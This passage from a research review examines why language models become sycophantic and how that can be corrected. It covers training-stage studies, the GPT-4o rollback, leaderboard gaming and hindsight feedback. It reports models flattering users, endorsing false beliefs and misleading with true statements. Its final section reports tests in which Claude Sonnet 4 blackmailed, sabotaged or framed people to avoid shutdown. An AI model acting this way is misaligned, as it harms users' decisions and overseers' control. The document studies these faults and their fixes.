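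Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy. In each model they identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally per example in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. Most of the top-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematics or programming exercises, so the pattern probably reflects something besides sycophancy, such as a cheerful style. In the preference data, the preferred replies activated it slightly more than the rejected ones in all three families, as one would expect if preferences encourage sycophancy.

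Language models graded the replies in all three benchmarks. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, none of which involved asking people how they perceived the replies. Some of the validation that appears after fine-tuning may be ordinary courtesy, which Li and colleagues wouldn't count as sycophancy.

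### Approval inherited through fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data can reflect what earlier raters approved of. Suppose a commercial chatbot learns from its raters to congratulate people who invest in a cousin's restaurant, and another developer fine-tunes a new model on that chatbot's replies. The new model will congratulate such investors before anyone has rated its own replies, and later preference training may not strengthen the habit. Someone comparing the training stages would then attribute the habit to fine-tuning, even though it began with the first chatbot's raters.

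Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger, preference-trained models wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data, and that they can't trace the influence of those models in their study. One of their comparisons suggests the influence could be large. On open-ended requests for advice, people validated the asker's feelings in 19% of their replies, and base models did so in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies. After fine-tuning, the figure was 65% to 84%. Imitating ordinary human advice is unlikely to have produced that increase. The fine-tuning examples probably came from chatbots, or from people developers had asked to write in that style.

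The preference data often didn't record human preferences. Judging by the dataset names, one of SmolLM3's sets paired replies from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with replies from one with 0.6 billion, and a language model judged some of OLMo 3's pairs. Training on such pairs mainly teaches a model to write like the larger model or to produce replies the judge rates highly. The results therefore show that preference training as these developers practised it added little sycophancy on average, but they don't show that training on people's preferences is harmless.

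Yang and colleagues examined one set of human choices, Reddit users' votes on replies that other people wrote. By their internal measure, the preferred reply was the more sycophantic one in 52% to 53% of pairs. This fits the mild preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, but Reddit voters are bystanders who usually don't share the asker's belief or hope.

Experiments on small open models can show that sycophancy can appear with little contribution from preference training, but not how much that training contributes in a commercial assistant. The three model families made only one pass through their preference pairs. A company can optimize against a reward model for longer and use signals from its own users, and a single update can make its assistant noticeably more sycophantic, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement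 learning and that some forms of sycophancy increased during it, which suggests that both reinforcement learning and earlier training matter in commercial models.

A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on replies that people wrote without chatbots and the other on chatbot replies, and then give both the same training on human choices. If only the second copy became sycophantic during fine-tuning, the likely cause would be that the chatbots that wrote its replies had themselves been trained on people's approval.

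### Training for warmth

Supervised fine-tuning alone can cause sycophancy, even when nobody intends it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, without using any ratings. The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

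The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every task. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These are large increases, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than any of these averages and presumably refer to particular models and kinds of prompt.

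The gap between warm and original models also grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when a message expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, compared with 6.8 on questions without added beliefs or emotions. Under Shapira and colleagues' narrow definition, only the difference of about 4 points counts as sycophancy. The rest is a more general loss of accuracy that agreement with the user can't explain.

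Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations:

- They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning as such wasn't to blame.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points.
- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only such tests would usually have missed the problem.
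- Asking three of the models for warmth in a prompt, without training, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

The cold and warm replies may differ in other ways, but these controls make warmth the most likely cause. They don't show why warmth lowers accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on human text may associate kindness with softening the truth. They also suggest that raters may have taught models to put harmony first. If so, warmth training would strengthen an effect of earlier training on raters' approval. GPT-4o, which wrote the warm replies, had also been through preference training.

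Warmth training may make models less safe as well as less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. Both findings could be true if warm models still refuse plain requests but comply with more elaborate ones. Cheung and Yang also ask whether the problem is warmth itself or the choice of training examples, and they build examples in which a warm assistant calms a disagreeable user. Such examples could teach a model to be warm without giving in.

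### Misleading replies without false statements

The benchmarks used in the dispute over training stages measure agreement and flattery but not spin. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as statements made without regard to whether they are true, introduces an index of how indifferent a model is to truth, and distinguishes four forms of bullshit. The examples in the table are invented replies to the user whose cousin owns a restaurant.

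| Form | Example | Would a check for false statements catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | "This is a chance to be part of something special." | No, because it makes no checkable claim |
| Paltering, or misleading with true statements | "Your cousin's last restaurant was full every weekend." (It went bankrupt.) | No |
| Weasel words | "Many people would see real potential here." | No, because it is too vague to be wrong |
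| Unverified claims | "Restaurants on that street do very well." | Only if the claim turns out to be false |

The researchers tested models on marketplace conversations, political questions and 2,400 scenarios involving 100 different AI assistants. Preference training with reinforcement learning significantly increased bullshit. Having models reason step by step before answering also increased some forms of it, particularly empty rhetoric and paltering. The reasoning seems to have given models more opportunity to work out what would sound good, although it is often used to make answers more accurate.

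Weasel words were the most common form in political contexts. Their use makes sense for a model that has learned from people with opposing views, since a vague sentence gives neither side much to dislike. This vagueness also resembles a campaign's message to a mixed audience more than sycophancy.

The shopping assistants studied by Liang and colleagues played down products' faults. This fits the finding that approval encourages spin, as do the misleading arguments studied by Wen and colleagues. In these cases, the evaluator lacked either the omitted facts or the time to look for them. Yang and colleagues' argument against blaming preferences therefore doesn't extend to spin. Applying the measures from *Machine Bullshit* to the successive versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would show whether spin is also largely present before preference training.

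## What happened when deployed assistants were tuned to user reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In training the update, engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

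### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT combines many small changes to training, which engineers test separately and then merge. After supervised fine-tuning, engineers use reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. The rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

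The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so they had probably influenced training before April.

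A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user feedback.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user feedback | Flattering reply's overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.1 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 |

If two changes each move 10 points of weight to user feedback, training still favours the frank reply after either one alone, but favours flattery after both. Something like this may explain how changes that "had looked beneficial individually" produced a sycophantic model, though neither account gives the actual weights.

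### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

The company then tried several candidate models on small groups of users. A version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

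Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying the team had objected to HH, which was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

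The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups would probably do well whether or not its advice was sound. A campaign that counted donations to check whether a fundraising email was honest would make the same mistake.

### Withdrawal and new release rules

Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

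The A/B test may still have been right about the average user, because the complaints came from the company's most vocal users, while the test averaged over everyone who tried the model. Most people may have kept liking HH until OpenAI removed it.

OpenAI said the restored version, from late March, had "more balanced" behaviour, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had been too sycophantic. The company kept the March version partly for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If that version was already too sycophantic, the reward added in April can't be the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

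OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would block a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality flaws, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, it said it would change how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

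It remains unclear how much each change contributed. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have played a part, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company identified one cause, too much weight on the conversations that users liked. Both could be true if user feedback caused most of the sycophancy and the other changes added to it. Engineers could test this by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison in either of its accounts. It also doesn't report how much more often the new model endorsed false beliefs, so the case is better evidence that approval can mislead people deciding whether to release a model than of how much sycophancy a given reward produces.

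### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Developers can also tune models to the reactions of people outside their own products. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena, then Arena) vote between anonymous replies, and the site converts their votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

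*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Private testing can raise a score through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the winner's curse, which was the complaint.

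The size of the benefit is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate from 50% to less than 52%. It also says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

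New votes correct for luck, but a version that voters really prefer keeps its advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. It has called optimizing for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". The programmer Simon Willison objects that letting companies choose among dozens of versions encourages them "to game the system". The Llama 4 case supports this concern. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

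Singh and colleagues also tested what developers could gain by training on the site's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena comparisons. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model much better at winning these comparisons without improving its general knowledge. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how human voters would respond. The gain may include real improvement on the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask.

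Arena's rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allow developers to test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the conversations from those tests. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release, and keeps a public list of retired models. According to Arena (2026), more than 5 million votes also power Max, a system that chooses which model answers a user, so the votes now influence what people read as well as how models rank.

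### What voters reward

Voters reward accuracy, but not very strongly when the errors are moderate. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to score each reply's accuracy from 0 to 10, and estimated how accuracy, style and which model wrote the reply affected votes. The table gives their results for a voter with average tastes, when two replies differ in only one respect.

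| Difference between the replies | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Length can therefore make up for errors. By the same estimates, a reply that scores 7 for accuracy but is one standard deviation longer would beat a perfectly accurate one 52% to 53% of the time. Voters also slightly penalise expressions of uncertainty, even when accuracy is equal.

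Under the covariance condition, training on these votes should raise accuracy unless a model's longer drafts are also less accurate. They may well be, since chatbots usually got a larger share of their facts wrong when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to pack in facts. Fradkin and colleagues constrained their main statistical model so that accuracy could only help a reply or make no difference, which means it couldn't have detected a preference for errors. When they removed this constraint for individual voters, the model fitted the data equally well with 10% of voters mildly preferring less accurate replies. Some of these apparent preferences may be due to mistakes by the model that scored accuracy.

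*Style Over Substance* (2025) also suggests that presentation can outweigh truth when evaluators judge answers. In its experiment, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made language models noticeably better judges but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements, presumably because a separate score does little to help people who can't spot the errors.

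Arena's operators have tried to separate style from substance by estimating the effect of each on votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, found that length had the largest effect of any style feature. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. In a later analysis of tone, Arena found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

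These win rates look inconsistent with Fradkin and colleagues' finding that positive tone hardly matters, probably because enthusiastic replies also tend to have other features that voters like, such as length, and Arena's win rates include the effect of those features. Training on the votes would still make replies more enthusiastic, because training reinforces any feature that is more common in winning replies. An enthusiastic tone isn't the same as sycophancy, though. More direct evidence of a preference for sycophancy comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena's users preferred the more agreeable reply even when the user had made an invalid moral claim.

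Small effects of style on individual votes can change rankings substantially. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from a similar site run by the French government. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 53%. But adjusting for all the presentation features they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. There was no clear evidence that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability better than the original. These adjustments may remove some real quality, since a longer answer can be more complete and bold text can make an answer easier to use.

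*From Lists to Emojis* reports that human evaluators and the models trained to predict their preferences favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that biased examples were enough to introduce a significant bias even when they made up less than 1% of the training data.

### Why people reward flattering advice

In *Position*, a conference paper on assistants and well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings given at the end of a reply reward whatever feels supportive at that moment. A user who asks about investing in a cousin's restaurant rates the answer today but may not learn for a year whether it was right. If the investment loses money, nothing in the training data connects the loss with the advice.

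Experiments show that people like sycophantic advice even when it makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceptive or illegal behavior. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

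The 2025 preprint of the study reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, so its maker would have seen all three measures improve. The researchers conclude that anyone may be susceptible to sycophancy, not only vulnerable or inexperienced users.

The researchers also looked for a possible cause in the replies, and found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Leaving this out can amount to spin. The user may not notice what is missing, and the other person never rates the reply.

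### Confirmation without progress

Even a perfectly rational user can become overconfident by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a model of a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user sees some initial evidence d₀, forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a further example, d₁. If it draws its examples from the real world, the user's beliefs gradually move toward the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true. In that case,

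E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where p(h | d₀) is the probability that the user gives hypothesis h before talking to the chatbot. The left side is the average probability afterwards, taken over all the hypotheses the user might have stated and all the examples the chatbot might have given. On average, the conversation brings users no closer to the truth.

Individual users still change their minds. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to guess the rule, which is "any even numbers". Seventy guess "numbers rising by two" and 30 guess correctly. A sycophantic chatbot shows the first group sequences such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules but are more likely under the narrower one, so these people become surer of their mistake. The other 30 see varied even numbers and become surer of the right answer. Nearly everyone is more confident, but about 70 people are still wrong.

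In the model, users become more confident because they treat the examples as unbiased evidence. Someone who knew that the chatbot had chosen the examples to fit the guess would have no reason to become more confident.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction by giving this number puzzle to 557 participants. Each person talked to a version of GPT-5.1, made a guess in each of three rounds and rated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100.

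| Examples the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The unmodified model gave results much like those of the model told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified model, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant.

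In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise did. GPT-5.1 may have confirmed guesses because training on user approval taught it to agree, but Batista and Griffiths point out that it may also have interpreted a request for help as a request for supporting examples.

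Of the people who saw random examples, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. A developer who ranked the chatbots by completion rate would have put the most informative one last.

### When users reward disagreement

Some users want criticism. In Arena's analysis of tone, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that these were often replies to requests such as "Roast me". A chatbot that insults someone on request is doing what the user asked, so this is weak evidence that people reward unwelcome corrections. Sharma and colleagues' study provides better evidence, because its crowdworkers mostly preferred a correction to a reply that endorsed a misconception if the correction came with an explanation.

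The reaction to HH shows that people can also object to obvious flattery. Users may be judging how sincere a reply seems more than how accurate it is. If so, training on their ratings would discourage crude praise but not subtler agreement. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

### Return visits as a measure of success

Those later complaints followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo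 whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The share of people returning daily or weekly was already an important measure inside OpenAI by the April update. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches this figure "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI using return visits to compare finished models, not as a reward during training. This selects less strongly than training a reward model to predict whether users will keep talking, as Chai did. It can still favour sycophancy, since HH did well on return visits.

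Frequent use is also weak evidence that a chatbot benefits people. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company that counts every return visit as a success can't distinguish users who are helped by ChatGPT from users who have become dependent on it.

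OpenAI has since let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This avoids imposing one tone on everyone, but also gives users' tastes more influence over the answers they get. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the effect of matching replies to individual tastes. Using simulated users, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies with replies picked from ten models to suit each user. The tailored replies won 65% of the time. The models that produced them averaged 63 points on an index of ability, compared with 70 for Gemini.

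## Which corrections hold up beyond the cases they were designed for

Letting users choose a "candid" or "friendly" assistant changes its tone, but not what its training rewards. Honesty instructions in a prompt, rules for fundraisers, warnings to legislators and checks before a release can stop some bad messages, but none changes the score used to select messages. To correct the training itself, developers can change the reward, collect judgements only once the consequences are known, change the examples a model imitates, or teach it principles meant to cover cases nobody wrote an example for.

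A correction generalizes if it works on topics, users or pressures that were not in its training or the tests used to develop it. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to correct people who get dates and capital cities wrong, and the assistant stops endorsing such mistakes. A user who wants to put $20,000 into a cousin's restaurant would be a harder test, because the topic is new and no reference book contains the answer. That user might also get upset at the first warning, or repeat the question until the assistant gives in. A good correction should still work under that pressure, without making the assistant contradict users who are right.

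### Penalties for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the score of every reply that endorses it. With β defined as before, so that a small β means strong optimization, the penalty is

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the original model's endorsing replies and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. If every endorsing reply scores d points more than every correction, the penalty is d, which cancels the advantage exactly. If the corrections already have the higher average, λ is zero and training goes ahead unchanged. Of all the models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the original, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary preference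 training.

The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimizes. On one hypothetical prompt, every correction scores 1, 99% of endorsements score 0, and the other 1% are charming enough to score 5. The formula gives no penalty at a β of 2 or 1, but it gives a penalty of 1.7 points at 0.5, where training is harder. A developer who calculated the penalty for gentle training and then trained harder would have no protection. Even the correct penalty only holds the number of endorsements steady, and at a β of 0.5 nearly all of them would be the charming kind.

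Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't rise on average. Suppose two kinds of false belief are equally common, a model initially endorses 20% of each, and β is 1. The reward is one point higher for endorsement when users are too hopeful about their businesses, and one point higher for correction when they get a date wrong. A penalty of about 0.3 on endorsement keeps the average at 20%, but the model now endorses 34% of the false hopes and only 6% of the wrong dates.

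Shapira and colleagues describe their analysis of the correction as theoretical. The nearest experiment they cite is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic replies from best-of-n selection. That is a fairly mild test, because selecting among a few drafts exploits errors in the measure less than long training can. Errors are likely whether a developer uses a language model, a small classifier or a reading of the model's internal activity to detect agreement, because users often only imply what they believe, and a reply can endorse a belief by framing the facts selectively. Training against an imperfect detector could therefore lower the model's sycophancy score while teaching it to replace "you're right" with a selective list of true points on the user's side.

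The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy that a model had before preference training. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions just as often before this training as after it, so there was no increase for the penalty to prevent.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing raters' choices with explicit rules or oversight by another model. This avoids raters' biases, but the outcome then depends on the rules. Some of the criteria that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested sounded attractive but made models agree inappropriately more often.

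### Rewards for correct answers

A reward that scores accuracy separately removes the incentive to endorse a false answer, at least on the questions it covers. It is less certain whether the benefit extends to other questions. Two of the model families that Yang and colleagues studied provide some evidence, because after preference training their developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows how often the models behaved sycophantically before and after that last stage.

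| Sycophantic behaviour | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their framing | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Five of the six figures rose, although most of the changes are too small to mean much. The first row is the most surprising, since its questions are about mathematics and medicine and have right answers. A model can evidently learn to answer correctly without learning to defend the answer. If no simulated user objects during training, a model that would keep its answer when challenged gets the same reward as one that would abandon it.

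Neither developer designed this stage as a remedy for sycophancy, so the figures aren't evidence against a reward for accuracy after a user pushes back. Using such a reward for personal advice would also require a fact-checker, and checking claims one by one would still miss whatever the assistant left out.

### Judgements made in hindsight

Someone who has experienced the consequences of following advice can notice an omission that a fact-checker would miss. Liang and colleagues apply this to training by simulating the consequences. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, asks an assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see the full table of their features. After the customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what happens next. For instance, the customer may discover that the television isn't 8K. The evaluator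 compares two such episodes and chooses the better one only after these outcomes have been simulated. In ordinary preference training, the evaluator would choose as soon as the conversation ended.

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages of the same quantity, the customer's utility U(s) in a state of the world s:

immediate value = average of U(s) over the states the customer now believes in

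hindsight value = average of U(s) over the states a separate model of the world predicts

The assistant can raise the immediate value by changing what the customer believes, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer excludes the conversation from the information used for the prediction.

In the shopping task, buying a product that fails the requirement has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and buying a suitable product has up to 1, depending on its price. Suppose none of the televisions is 8K, but a false claim leaves the customer 90% sure that one of them is.

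| Assistant's reply | Customer's decision | Immediate value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option A is 8K" (false) | Buys A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |
| "None of these is 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it gave option A a 30% chance of being 8K, the false reply would score −0.4, and the honest one would still score higher. If it put the chance above 50%, it would reward the false reply. Nothing the assistant told the customer could cause such an error, but long training could still teach it to recommend the products that the simulation overrates.

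Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each setting. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated both the outcomes and the evaluator, so most of the extra computation went into running that model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, but both rose with hindsight feedback.

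They then had 200 people use two versions of the shopping assistant.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have no reason to prefer the second assistant. Yet people who used the first assistant did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. All the participants picked questions from a short menu and read replies generated in advance for ten scenarios, so the study in effect compared ten pairs of scripts. But the hindsight version did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two odd scripts are unlikely to have produced the gap.

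In this study, the correction carried over from simulated customers to real ones in the same task. To see whether it carried over to other tasks, Liang and colleagues gave standard tests to a model they had trained only on shopping. Its average score for avoiding fabrication was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. On sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the corresponding scores were 0.667, 0.685 and 0.700. The improvement in sycophancy is small, and they don't give a margin of error for it.

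The shopping assistant's training may explain the difference between the two tests. The assistant had learned not to invent features, and it then invented less in other settings. But its customers had requirements rather than mistaken opinions, so it got little practice in disagreeing. Hindsight therefore looks more promising against spin, including spin that relies on false statements, than against sycophancy.

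It also depends on knowing the outcome, which the table of features supplied in the shopping task. A simulation of investing in the cousin's restaurant would have no such table and could draw only on how restaurants usually fare. It could penalise an assistant for ignoring the risk of failure, but it couldn't reveal that this cousin's last restaurant went bankrupt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages and distant effects would need more elaborate simulations.

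Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure real outcomes instead, such as whether people later regret a decision or make progress toward their goals. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these. But feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows. A year after the conversation, how the restaurant was doing would also depend on the rent, the chef and the local economy, so a developer would need many cases to learn whether the advice had been good.

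### Changing the examples

An earlier approach leaves the reward unchanged and adds examples to the training data. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on synthetic prompts in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. This is safer than using only examples of disagreement, because a model could get all of those right by contradicting the user every time. Including examples where the user is right makes the correct answer depend on the claim itself.

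Yang and colleagues recommend starting even earlier, by selecting and supplementing the data at every stage from pretraining onward, because most of the sycophancy they measured was present by the end of fine-tuning. They also suggest that responsibility lies more with the developers who choose that data than with people's preferences.

The theory of selection gives one reason to expect this to help, since preference training has little sycophancy to amplify if the model almost never endorses a false belief beforehand. If training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.3, a model that starts at 30% rises to 36%, while one that starts at 1% rises to only 1.3%. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on data chosen in this way. They show where a correction might act, but not how a developer should recognise the examples to remove.

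An experiment on a different fault suggests that removing bad examples isn't enough. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in fictional tests where doing so would let it reach its goal or avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned the model on several sets of examples and repeated the tests.

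| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with only the replies that resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with replies that also reasoned about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 0% to 1% |

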